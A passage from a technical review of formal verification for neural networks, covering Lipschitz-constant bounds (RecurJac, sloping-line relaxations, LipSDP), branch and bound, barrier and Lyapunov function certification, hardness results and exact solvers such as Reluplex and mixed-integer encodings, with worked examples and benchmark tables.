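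Shi and colleagues proved that any other valid upper or lower line is looser at every J strictly between lo and hi. A line above max(J, 0) must pass on or above both of its end points, and because max(J, 0) is convex, the lowest such line joins them. The same argument with the directions reversed applies to min(J, 0), which is concave. Fast-Lin and CROWN also need a line below the ReLU, where many slopes are valid and none is always best. Here max(J, 0) needs only an upper line and min(J, 0) only a lower one, so there are no slopes to tune.

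The theorem covers one neuron at a time and does not make the bound for the whole network optimal, because the slopes of different neurons depend on each other. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for example, the new method returns the same loose interval as Fast-Lip, from 0 to 2.

### RecurJac as the case with horizontal lines

A horizontal line does not depend on J, so the substitution stops there and cannot use what J shares with other derivatives. Shi and colleagues proved that their method returns exactly RecurJac's bounds if it uses horizontal lines wherever the sign of J is unknown. RecurJac is therefore doing ordinary backward substitution when it merges weight matrices.

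A variant of the worked example shows the difference. The margin is b1 − 2 · b2 plus a constant, and the ball has radius 3, so a1 and b2 are uncertain and a2 and b1 are always on. The margin's derivatives with respect to a1 and a2 both equal J, which lies between −1 and 1. If s is the slope of a1, the derivative with respect to x is Js − 0.5J.

1. RecurJac puts Js between −1 and 1 and 0.5J between −0.5 and 0.5, so its result is −1.5 to 1.5.
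2. The sloping lines give Js ≤ 0.5J + 0.5. Subtracting 0.5J cancels J and leaves an upper bound of 0.5.
3. The lower line gives −0.5 in the same way.

The exact Lipschitz constant is 0.5, so the sloping lines give the exact value and RecurJac gives three times the exact value. In the original worked example, all the signs are known, and both methods return the exact constant, 1.

The same relaxation applies to the absolute value. If a partial derivative J lies between −1 and 1.5, the line through the endpoints of the graph of |J| gives the bound |J| ≤ 0.2J + 1.2, whereas RecurJac would use the constant 1.5.

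### Splitting uncertain neurons

Branch and bound can tighten the result further. The program picks an uncertain neuron and bounds the Lipschitz constant twice, with the neuron's slope fixed first at 1 and then at 0. The larger of the two bounds holds for the whole ball. The program then splits the case with the largest bound again, since that case alone limits the result. It can stop at any time with a valid bound. To choose a neuron, Shi and colleagues estimate the gain from splitting each one as the area between its two lines, (hi − lo)²/2, multiplied by its coefficient in the current expression.

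Splitting a neuron leaves the pre-activation bounds of the other neurons unchanged, so some cases may combine slopes that no input produces. The bound can then stay above the exact constant even when no neuron is left to split. On one small test network, the branching finished in 14 seconds, within its 60-second limit, and gave a bound of 15.82, compared with the exact constant of 15.71.

In the worked example, with a ball of radius up to 2, b2 is the only neuron to split. The derivative is 0.5 when b2 is off and 1 when it is on, so the overall Lipschitz constant stays 1 and the certified radius stays 0.5. The split also divides the ball at 0, and certifying each side by its own slope gives the exact radius, 1. On the right side, this requires using the sign of the slope, because its size alone would certify only 0.5.

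The calculation is simple because the input 0 lies on the border between the pieces. At 0.1, the margin is 0.6, and a path to the left crosses 0.1 of the steeper piece and then 1 of the shallower one. Finding the exact radius of 1.1 requires adding the decreases in the margin over both pieces. With many inputs and neurons, paths can cross very many pieces, and tracking them all amounts to exact verification.

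### Constants for image classifiers and the radii they certify

Shi and colleagues averaged their l-infinity constants over 100 test images per dataset. The three-layer network has only 20 neurons in each hidden layer, and the other networks are convolutional.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Sloping lines | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
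| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | not run |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | not run |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | not run |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | not run |

The advantage over RecurJac grows from a factor of 1.6 on the smallest network to 12 and 28 on the six-layer ones. The new method takes 5 seconds per image on the smallest network, compared with 0.2 for RecurJac. It takes 30 seconds on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network and over two minutes on the six-layer TinyImageNet network. Branching cut the constant by 42 percent on the network with 40 hidden neurons but by less than 1 percent on the next one, where branching for a minute settled only a few of the many uncertain neurons.

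Good relaxations matter more than splitting. LipBaB, an earlier method by Bhowmick and colleagues, also uses branch and bound and would eventually reach the exact Lipschitz constant, but it bounds each case with intervals. After about a minute on the three-layer network, its bound was 948, looser than the sloping-line relaxation gives without any splitting. LipMIP, the solver-based exact method, had an upper bound of 14,219 after two minutes.

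In one test, on a depth-2 network with synthetic data, RecurJac gave a tighter bound (15.45) than the sloping lines did before branching (16.00). The exact constant was 15.42. Sloping lines should never give a looser bound than intervals if both start from the same pre-activation bounds, so the two programs probably started from different ones.

Shi and colleagues' constant covers the whole vector of class scores, so the certified l-infinity radius is the margin divided by twice the constant. For an image with a margin of 10, the MNIST constant of 397 certifies a radius of 10/794, or about 0.0126, and the CIFAR-10 constant of 1.05 million certifies about 0.0000048, provided that the constants hold on balls at least that large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, the MNIST radius is about three levels and the CIFAR-10 radius is about 1/800 of one level. An ordinary stored image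 cannot change by so little, so the CIFAR-10 certificate covers no stored image except the original. This would be true even without the division by 2.

Verifiers that bound the output certify far larger changes on networks of similar size. Han and Kim used alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that classifications of CIFAR-10 images stay the same for changes of up to 2/255, or 0.0078, which is about 1,600 times larger. They trained their networks to be robust, which accounts for some of the difference.

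The bounds also get looser as the ball grows. On a three-layer network with synthetic data, RecurJac and the sloping lines both reached the exact constant, 15.49, for a ball of radius 0.01. For radius 0.2, RecurJac gave 65.3 and the sloping lines gave 40.3, or 32.7 with branching. Semidefinite programming gave a smaller bound, 27.3, that holds for all inputs. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which bound propagation becomes uninformative on large regions, while on small enough ones an algorithm can compute the local constant to high accuracy in polynomial time.

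### Semidefinite bounds in the l2 norm

Shi and colleagues consider only the l-infinity norm and warn that their bounds could be much looser for the l2 norm, because linear propagation bounds each neuron separately. Semidefinite programming suits l2 better. It is a form of optimisation in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced the standard method of this kind, LipSDP, in 2019.

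LipSDP compares two arbitrary inputs. Let Δx be the difference between them, Δf the resulting change in the output, and Δz and Δh the changes in one neuron's pre-activation and output. A ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so Δh lies between 0 and Δz, which is the same as

Δh · (Δh − Δz) ≤ 0

For an activation function with slopes between α and β, the constraint is (Δh − αΔz)(Δh − βΔz) ≤ 0. LipSDP gives each neuron r a weight λ(r) of at least 0 and looks for weights such that, for all values of Δx and of the Δh,

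L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² + Σ λ(r) · Δh(r) · (Δh(r) − Δz(r)) ≥ 0

The sum is never positive for changes that the network can produce, so ‖Δf‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. The left-hand side is quadratic, so requiring it never to be negative constrains the eigenvalues of a matrix. A solver can therefore search for the weights that allow the smallest L.

The function g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| and has Lipschitz constant 1. With L = 1 and both weights equal to 2, the left-hand side becomes (Δx − Δh1 + Δh2)², which is never negative, so LipSDP proves the exact constant. The product of the layers' l2 norms gives a bound of 2. On the worked example, LipSDP gives the exact global constant, 2, and certifies a radius of 0.25, compared with 0.158 from the l2 layer norms.

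LipSDP is slow on large networks because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and so grows with both depth and width. In Shi and colleagues' tests on three-layer networks, it took 11 seconds with 32 neurons per hidden layer and 103 seconds with 64, and returned no result within 1,000 seconds with 128. Standard algorithms solve semidefinite programs to a fixed precision in polynomial time, so Xu and Sivaranjani overstate the growth in computation when they call it exponential in depth, but it is still steep enough to exclude deep networks.

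### Local slope limits, layer by layer

LipSDP lets every ReLU have any slope from 0 to 1, so its constant is global. In a small ball, many neurons never switch and their slopes are known exactly. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local uses this, and also divides the large matrix condition into small ones that it handles in sequence. At each layer it does the following:

1. It computes an l2 Lipschitz constant for each neuron's pre-activation as a function of the network's input.
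2. It multiplies that constant by the radius of the ball. The pre-activation cannot move further than this from its value at the centre.
3. It uses the resulting range to narrow the neuron's slope limits. For a ReLU that stays on, both limits become 1.
4. It chooses the layer's weights λ by solving a small problem that involves two consecutive weight matrices, and passes a matrix that summarises the layers so far to the next layer.

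For fixed weights λ, the small conditions together are equivalent to the large one. The method can lose precision in the last step because it chooses each layer's weights without knowing all the layers that follow, but its computation grows only linearly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) adds that the memory needed by ECLipsE, the earlier global version, does not grow with depth. The local method has three variants: one with a separate weight for every neuron, a faster one with a single weight per layer, and one that replaces the solver with a formula and takes almost no time.

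In the worked example, with a ball of radius just under 2, only b2 still has a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1. The semidefinite bound falls from 2 to 1, the exact local constant, and the certified radius rises to 0.5.

Xu and Sivaranjani's bounds approached the gradient norm at the centre on random, untrained networks with leaky ReLUs. For one with 30 layers, the product of layer norms was about 3 × 10^10 and the gradient norm at the centre was 0.0015. The most accurate variant's bound fell sharply once the radius shrank to 1/25. No valid bound can be lower than the gradient norm at the centre, so the method is nearly exact on the smallest balls. But a network this flat is unusually favourable, and the cap at R limits the radius that a constant computed on a tiny ball can certify.

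Their more realistic test used a trained network with three hidden layers and a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU. On 20 MNIST images, the local bounds certified an average l2 radius 6.14 times as large as the product of layer norms did. That product is a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show whether the method would certify more than CROWN.

### Other recent bounds on local change

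An upper bound alone doesn't show how close it is to the exact value. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, propose a test that can sometimes confirm that a bound is exact for networks with one hidden layer. They bound the largest distance that the output can move from its value at x0 within an l2 ball. They call this a local Lipschitz constant, although it is a distance, not a rate. Their semidefinite program describes a ReLU with input z and output h more fully than slope limits do, using the facts that h and h − z are never negative and their product is always zero. If the solution of the dual problem satisfies a rank condition, the bound is exact and the solution also gives the worst input. The program is too large for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near x0.

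Like a Lipschitz constant, this distance ignores direction, so even its exact value certifies no radius beyond 0.5 on the worked example.

*ExLipBaB* (2026) uses branch and bound to compute exact Lipschitz constants for piecewise linear networks, including those with GroupSort, an activation function that sorts its inputs in small groups. When a case has no uncertain neurons left, its constant is exact and is also a lower bound for the whole region, so the program can stop early and report both an upper and a lower bound.

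Smooth activation functions allow a refinement that ReLUs do not. The slope of tanh is a bell-shaped function of the pre-activation, so one can bound it above and below by lines and substitute back through the layers to the input. This keeps some of the slope's dependence on x, which Shi and colleagues' method loses by letting an uncertain ReLU have any slope from 0 to 1. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) derives such lines for tanh and the sigmoid. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds on the gradient to check functions that certify the safety of a controlled system.

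Local information does not always help much. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) adapts LipSDP to recurrent networks by treating each step of the input sequence as a layer. For short sequences, the bounds were about 1 percent above the largest rate of change found by search, and for long sequences they were about 30 percent above it. Narrowing the slope limits to match the known range of inputs improved the bounds only modestly. A system's whole operating range is much larger than a small ball around one image, so fewer neurons have a fixed slope across it.

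### Training and editing networks so that the bounds tighten

Changing the network itself can also tighten the bounds. Linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, where γ and ω are learned. The replaced neurons no longer need a relaxation because they are already linear. Chen and colleagues select neurons that are often uncertain and have little influence on the output. Han and Kim instead select uncertain neurons with a large influence, measured by the width of the neuron's pre-activation range times the size of its outgoing weight. They then retrain the network on adversarial examples, with an extra penalty for uncertainty in the remaining neurons.

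The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

| Training | Local l-infinity constant | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Certified training with interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
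| Grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

Grafting cut the constant by a factor of four and allowed robustness to be proved for many more images, but it lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. On a network with 17 million parameters, verified accuracy rose from 0.2 to 51.4 percent, while accuracy fell from 89.6 to 68.9 percent. On MNIST, Han and Kim's choice of neurons gave a verified accuracy of 81.8 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for Chen and colleagues' choice.

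The lemma Han and Kim use to explain these gains is false when neurons cancel. It states that replacing an uncertain ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 never increases the local Lipschitz constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, so its constant is 0, but replacing the first ReLU with 0.5x gives a function with slopes 0.5 and −0.5, whose constant is 0.5. Their choice of neurons also seems to matter little. When they grafted the neurons with the lowest scores instead of the highest, the constant was 17.49 instead of 16.63 and verified accuracy was 51.7 percent instead of 52.0. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having fewer uncertain neurons and from the retraining.

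Newer forms of certified training produce networks that can be verified on more images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the current approach as combining adversarial training with bounds from relaxations, which produces networks that branch and bound can then verify well. In Han and Kim's own comparison, two such methods reached 57.0 and 58.3 percent verified accuracy on the same small network, with an accuracy of about 71 percent. They took about three hours to train, whereas grafting without the extra penalty took 39 minutes and reached 51.6 percent verified accuracy.

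## What the signs of Jacobian entries prove

A Lipschitz constant limits how steep the margin can be but does not show which way it slopes. Fast-Lip and RecurJac discard the signs of the partial derivatives only when they combine their bounds into a norm, and those signs alone can prove properties that a Lipschitz constant cannot.

If the derivative with respect to one input is at least 0 throughout a ball or box, the output is monotone in that input there. Raising the input while the others stay fixed never lowers the output, because no linear piece along the way slopes downwards. If the lower bound on the derivative is strictly above 0, the region also contains no stationary point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero or, at a kink, where the Clarke Jacobian contains zero.

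### An exact radius from a loose interval

In the worked example, backward Fast-Lip bounded the derivative between 0 and 1.5 for balls of radius up to 2. Using 1.5 as a Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of only 1/3. But the lower bound of 0 proves that the margin never falls as x rises, so the smallest margin in a ball of size e is at its left end, x = −e. The margin there is 0.5 − 0.5e, which stays positive until e = 1. This gives the exact radius without using the loose upper bound of 1.5.

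Fast-Lip's interval includes 0, so it doesn't show whether the ball contains a stationary point. RecurJac's interval, 0.5 to 1, excludes 0, which proves that the ball contains no stationary point for any radius below 2. No method could extend this result to larger radii, because the margin has a minimum at x = −2.

A positive lower bound on the derivative also gives an upper bound on the exact radius. The margin falls by at least 0.5 for each unit that x moves left, so it must reach zero within a distance of 0.5/0.5 = 1. Together, RecurJac's interval and the Lipschitz certificate place the exact radius between 0.5 and 1, which requires computing the margin only at x0.

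The shortcut extends to many inputs if the region is a box, such as an l-infinity ball, and every partial derivative has a known sign over it. The smallest margin is then at one corner: each input with a non-negative derivative takes its lowest value, and each input with a non-positive derivative takes its highest. Consider the earlier network with gradient (s, 1 − s), and subtract 4.8 to make it a margin:

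g(x) = ReLU(x2 + 5) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 4.8

At (0, 0) the margin is 0.2. Both derivatives lie between 0 and 1, so the margin over the l-infinity ball of radius e is smallest at the corner (−e, −e), where it is 0.2 − e. The exact l-infinity radius is therefore 0.2, while Fast-Lip, with a Lipschitz constant of 2, certifies 0.1. In an l1 or l2 ball, the inputs share a limited total change, and the signs of the derivatives do not determine how the worst perturbation divides it between them.

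Image networks rarely meet this condition. A digit image has 784 pixels, and a single derivative of unknown sign leaves the worst corner undetermined. Many pixels barely affect the margin, so their derivatives are close to zero and even a narrow interval around them includes both positive and negative values. A verifier can still fix the inputs whose derivatives have known signs at their worst values and search only over the rest.

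### Stationary points in digit classifiers

A function has no stationary points in a region where at least one of its partial derivatives is never zero. Zhang and colleagues used this test on MNIST networks with 2 to 10 layers and 20 neurons per hidden layer. They took 500 images of the digit 1 that every network classified correctly, and bounded the gradient of the score for that class. For each image, they recorded the largest l2 and l-infinity balls in which RecurJac could prove that at least one derivative never reaches zero.

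The average radius fell steadily with depth. For the two-layer network it was infinite, so that network's score has no stationary point. This result depends on the activation function, a leaky ReLU whose slope is never below 0.3. With this activation, a pixel whose paths to the output have mostly positive weights can have a positive derivative at every input. If the network used ordinary ReLUs and all of them were uncertain, the lower bound on the derivative could never exceed 0, because every neuron might be off.

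Zhang and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the nearest adversarial example is harder to find in deeper networks, where a gradient-based search can get stuck in more places. The experiment supports this only weakly. RecurJac's bounds loosen with depth, so the radius could shrink even if the stationary points were no closer. The test can also fail when there are no stationary points. For example, the gradient (s, 1 − s) is never zero, yet the interval for each of its entries includes 0.

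### Monotone predictions of income

Monotonicity is more useful for data in which each input has a meaning. For example, a bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. Shi and colleagues tested their sloping-line bounds on the Adult dataset, where a network predicts whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its whole range in the data and kept the others fixed. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that the high-income score never falls as the feature rises.

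| Feature | Sloping lines | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 40% | 32% |
| Education level | 58% | 55% |
| Capital gain | 5% | 0% |
| Capital loss | 7% | 4% |
| Hours worked per week | 98% | 95% |

Neither method proved a decreasing relationship for any person. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but a failed proof may only mean that the bounds were too loose. When only one feature varies, the score is a piecewise linear function of that feature, so checking the slope of every piece would have settled each case.

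The certificates cover only changes to one feature at a time, and only for the people tested. If the network has a separate score for low income, the certificates do not cover the difference between the two scores, which determines the predicted probability of a high income.

### Gradients multiplied by dynamics

Control engineers need the direction of change to prove that a system stays safe. Let x be the system's state, such as a vehicle's position and heading, and let the dynamics f(x) be the rate at which each part of the state changes. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state and is negative at every unsafe one. If B can never go from nonnegative to negative, a system that starts with B(x) ≥ 0 never becomes unsafe.

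As the system moves, B changes at the rate ∇B(x)·f(x), its gradient multiplied by the dynamics. A common sufficient condition is

∇B(x)·f(x) + B(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0

This condition lets B fall while it is large but not when it is zero. If the system has a controller, some permitted control input must satisfy the condition at each state. A Lipschitz constant limits only the size of the first term, so it cannot rule out that B is falling at the boundary.

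The margin in the worked example can serve as a barrier function. Let the state be a number between −2 and 2, let the states below −1 be unsafe, and let the dynamics be f(x) = −x, which pulls the state towards 0. For x between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 and B is 0.5 + x, so the left-hand side is −x + 0.5 + x = 0.5. For x between −1 and 0, it is −0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5x = 0.5, so the condition holds in both ranges. Bounding the two terms with separate intervals would fail to prove this. Between 0 and 2, the product of the gradient and f is lowest at x = 2, where it is −2, and B is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.5. Adding these gives −1.5, even though the two minimums occur at different states. Linear bounds avoid this problem because the terms in x cancel.

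*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies this idea to barrier functions that are neural networks. The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and does the following on each:

1. It bounds B between two affine functions of x, as CROWN does.
2. It bounds each entry of the gradient between two affine functions of x, working back through the layers.
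3. It approximates the dynamics by their tangent at the centre of the simplex and adds a proven limit on the error.
4. It combines these into one affine lower bound on the left-hand side of the condition, and evaluates that bound at the corners. If every value is at least 0, the condition holds on the whole simplex.
5. If neither this bound nor a similar search for a violation settles the matter, it splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again.

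Steps 2 and 4 both involve products of two quantities that vary with x. The method replaces them with McCormick relaxations. If a is at least a0 and b is at least b0, then (a − a0)(b − b0) is never negative, so

ab ≥ a0·b + b0·a − a0·b0

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so affine bounds can replace both. The upper limits on a and b give a second inequality of the same kind, and the experiments use the average of the two.

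All the experiments use tanh networks, which suit the method better than ReLU networks because the derivative of tanh can be bounded by sloped lines. The baseline was dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas. On two benchmarks whose networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the new method took 145 seconds and dReal timed out.

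These systems have only two to four state variables, yet the hardest benchmark required about three million simplices and 36 minutes. The number of simplices needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Checking each activation region exactly

Instead of bounding a ReLU network's gradient, a program can compute it exactly within each activation region, where the gradient is a constant row w and only the dynamics vary. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* to check barrier functions without relaxing the network.

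Under mild conditions on B, no trajectory of the system x' = f(x) leaves the set where B is at least 0 if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every point x on the set's boundary, where w is the gradient of B in the linear region containing x. Where several regions meet, the inequality must hold for each of their gradients. Some earlier methods assigned the ReLU a slope of 0 or 1 at its kink, which is not rigorous. An exact method from 2023 handled kinks correctly but had to examine every combination of regions that meet, up to 2^n − 1 combinations for n regions.

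Ren and colleagues' program finds one region on the boundary by bisecting a line between a state with positive B and one with negative B. It then moves from region to region along the boundary and searches each one for the smallest value of w·f(x). Because the condition is exact, a negative value proves that the barrier function is invalid.

The program verified 17 of the 24 trained barrier functions and refuted the other 7. The 2023 method verified 5 and left the other 19 undecided. However, the program's running time rises steeply with the number of state variables. A network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons took 4 seconds for a system with two state variables, while one with only 20 neurons took five and a half hours for a system with six.

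*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the state where the system should come to rest, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. Hyperlyve trains a ReLU network as V, lists all its activation regions in the chosen domain, and checks in each that V is positive and decreasing. V is affine in each region, so its values at the corners show whether it is positive. To prove that V decreases, Hyperlyve bounds w·f(x) from above by an affine function and splits the region's bounding box if the bound is not negative. It then adds any violations to the training data and retrains V.

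Listing the regions is worthwhile when the dynamics are complicated and the network is small. Yarbrough and colleagues tested Hyperlyve against alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, on the same valid Lyapunov functions. For a two-joint robot arm with a neural network controller, Hyperlyve finished in 143 seconds on a 64-core processor, while the other two reached the one-hour limit. For the Lorenz system, a standard model with three variables, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds and Hyperlyve took 11.7. The Lyapunov networks in these tests had at most 48 hidden neurons. Larger networks can have far more regions. One with 8 inputs and 512 hidden neurons had 6.4 million, and listing them took almost 16 minutes, not including any check of the dynamics.

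Rounding errors make the check unreliable very close to the rest state, so Hyperlyve leaves out a box extending 10^−6 from it in each direction. Other tools in the comparison leave out between 10^−4 and 0.1. The check can therefore prove convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the rest state.

A more important problem is that Yarbrough and colleagues describe the whole domain as certified, although a trajectory can leave it while V is still decreasing, and nothing is proved about V outside. One of their benchmarks has the dynamics (−x1 + x1·x2, −x2) on the square [−10, 10]². At the state (9, 10), x1 grows at a rate of 81, so the trajectory leaves the square almost at once. The Lyapunov conditions guarantee convergence only from states in a sublevel set of V that lies entirely inside the domain.

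## Exact verification over continuous regions

When Fast-Lin or a Lipschitz constant fails to certify a ball, the ball may still be safe, and only an exact method is guaranteed to determine whether it is. Complexity theory explains why exact methods can need exponentially more computation in the worst case.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, and proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a region contains an input that violates a given property, such as a positive margin. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists.

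A violation of robustness always has a short proof, namely the activation pattern at the violating input. The network is affine on the region with that pattern, so a linear program can quickly find a violating input there. Nobody knows of a similarly short form of proof that works for every robust network. The rules of the verification competition VNN-COMP reflect this difference. As Ladner and colleagues explain, when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

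To show that the problem is hard, one can encode logic puzzles as networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark that turns random formulas into networks with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v hidden neurons. A network of that size can work as follows:

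1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true.
2. Each clause becomes one neuron. For the clause above, it is ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. Each variable also gets two neurons that detect values other than 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both ends of the interval and positive in between.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both the sum of the clause neurons and the sum of the detectors zero. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

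### Approximating the radius

Approximating the radius is also hard in the l1 norm. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of about ln n of the exact radius for every network with n neurons.

Their proof starts from the set-cover problem: given a collection of sets, find the fewest that together contain every element. Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3, and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. No single set is enough, so the smallest cover has two. In a simplified version of the proof, all inputs are 0 or 1:

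- Each set has an input u, which is 1 if we choose the set.
- Each element has a neuron that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the number of chosen sets containing the element. The result is 1 if the element is covered and 0 otherwise.
- The output is ReLU(number of covered elements − n + 1), which is 1 if all n elements are covered and 0 otherwise.

The network outputs 0 at the starting input, which is all zeros. Each chosen set adds 1 to the l1 distance, so the nearest input with a different output corresponds to the smallest cover. Set cover is known to be hard to approximate within a factor of about ln n, so the distance to that nearest input is equally hard to approximate.

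Real-valued inputs would allow a shortcut. Setting all three inputs to 0.5 makes every element count as covered at a distance of only 1.5. The full proof prevents this by first passing each input through

−ReLU(1/d − u) + ReLU(u − 1 + 1/d)

where d is the number of sets. The result is positive only if u is above 1 − 1/d, so half-choosing a set does not help. For each element, the network takes the largest of these values over the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest result over all elements. The output becomes positive only when the nearly full inputs form a cover.

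In this proof, n is the number of elements. Computing the maxima and minima takes additional ReLUs, so in terms of the number of neurons, the factor is a constant times the logarithm. The proof also does not work for the l-infinity norm, where raising all the inputs together is no larger a perturbation than raising one.

The 3-SAT network gives the stronger result that approximating the exact radius within any factor is as hard as solving 3-SAT, in every norm. Let V be the sum of its clause neurons and P the sum of its detectors, and let the margin be V + cP − 0.5. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 changes V by at most cP, so the margin at any input is at least the rounded V minus 0.5. If the formula has no solution, the rounded V is at least 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 throughout the cube. Extra ReLUs that clip the inputs to the range 0 to 1 extend this bound to all inputs,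 so the exact radius is infinite. If the formula has a solution, the margin is −0.5 at some corner of the cube, so the radius around the centre is finite. An algorithm that guaranteed any approximation factor would distinguish these two cases and so solve 3-SAT. The set-cover proof shows that approximation stays hard even when the decision is certain to change somewhere within distance d.

Jordan and Dimakis proved that the local Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate within a factor almost linear in d, where d is now the size of the network's description. For d = 10,000, a factor of ln d is about 9, while d^0.9 is about 4,000. Their proof uses the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. Earlier work had shown only that computing the global l2 constant exactly is NP-hard.

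Exact verification is easier when a network has few inputs. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons has at most on the order of n^d activation regions, so for a fixed d an algorithm can check them all in polynomial time. But with 300 neurons and five inputs, n^d is 2.4 trillion. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Stargalla proved that such enumeration is essentially optimal for several exact verification problems, assuming the exponential time hypothesis.

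### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems imply that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but not necessarily on the networks people train, which are not built to encode logic puzzles. For example, most neurons of a trained network may never switch within a small ball, which leaves far fewer cases to check.

Even a small network can be difficult to verify. Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex could take a few hours to verify a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons on a single data point.

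Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, takes a network and produces another that computes the same function but is harder to verify, because it turns neurons that never switch into uncertain ones. One way to do this uses the identity

t = ReLU(t − m) − ReLU(m − t) + m

If a neuron is always on and its pre-activation t passes through m somewhere in the ball, the right-hand side replaces it with two uncertain neurons. The outputs and the exact radius stay the same, but a verifier has more cases to consider.

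### Reluplex: splitting only when necessary

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs. It gives each ReLU two variables, t for its input and h for its output, and begins by enforcing only the linear constraints. If the solution satisfies h = max(t, 0) at every neuron, Reluplex has found a real violation. Otherwise, it picks a neuron where this equation fails, changes t or h to satisfy it, and uses the simplex algorithm to repair any linear constraint that this breaks. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, only if a neuron repeatedly needs repair.

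The earlier example of two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), with margin h1 − h2 + 0.2, shows why a split helps. Linear constraints alone allow a false margin of −0.3, but splitting on the second neuron rules it out:

- If the second neuron is on, h2 = x. Since h1 is at least x, the margin is at least 0.2.
- If it is off, h2 = 0. Since h1 is at least 0, the margin is again at least 0.2.

One split therefore gives the exact answer, although no choice of slopes could.

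Reluplex's constraints are linear, so it handles l-infinity balls, and l1 balls with an extension, but not l2 balls. Weng and colleagues found Reluplex feasible on MNIST only for networks with fewer than 100 neurons. Planet, a solver that Ehlers published in the same year, also splits on neurons but uses a SAT solver to organise the cases.

### One binary variable per uncertain neuron

Instead of designing a new solver, one can translate the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs have had decades of development. For an uncertain neuron with bounds l and u, the encoding adds a variable z that is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

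- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ t
- h ≤ u · z
- h ≤ t − l · (1 − z)

If z = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = t, and the first then requires t to be at least 0. If z = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second requires t to be at most 0. Together, the inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. A neuron that stays active or stays inactive over the whole region needs no binary variable.

In the worked example, only b2 needs one. For a ball of radius 1, its pre-activation is 0.5x, l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, so the inequalities become:

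- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ 0.5x
- h ≤ 0.5z
- h ≤ 0.5x + 0.5(1 − z)

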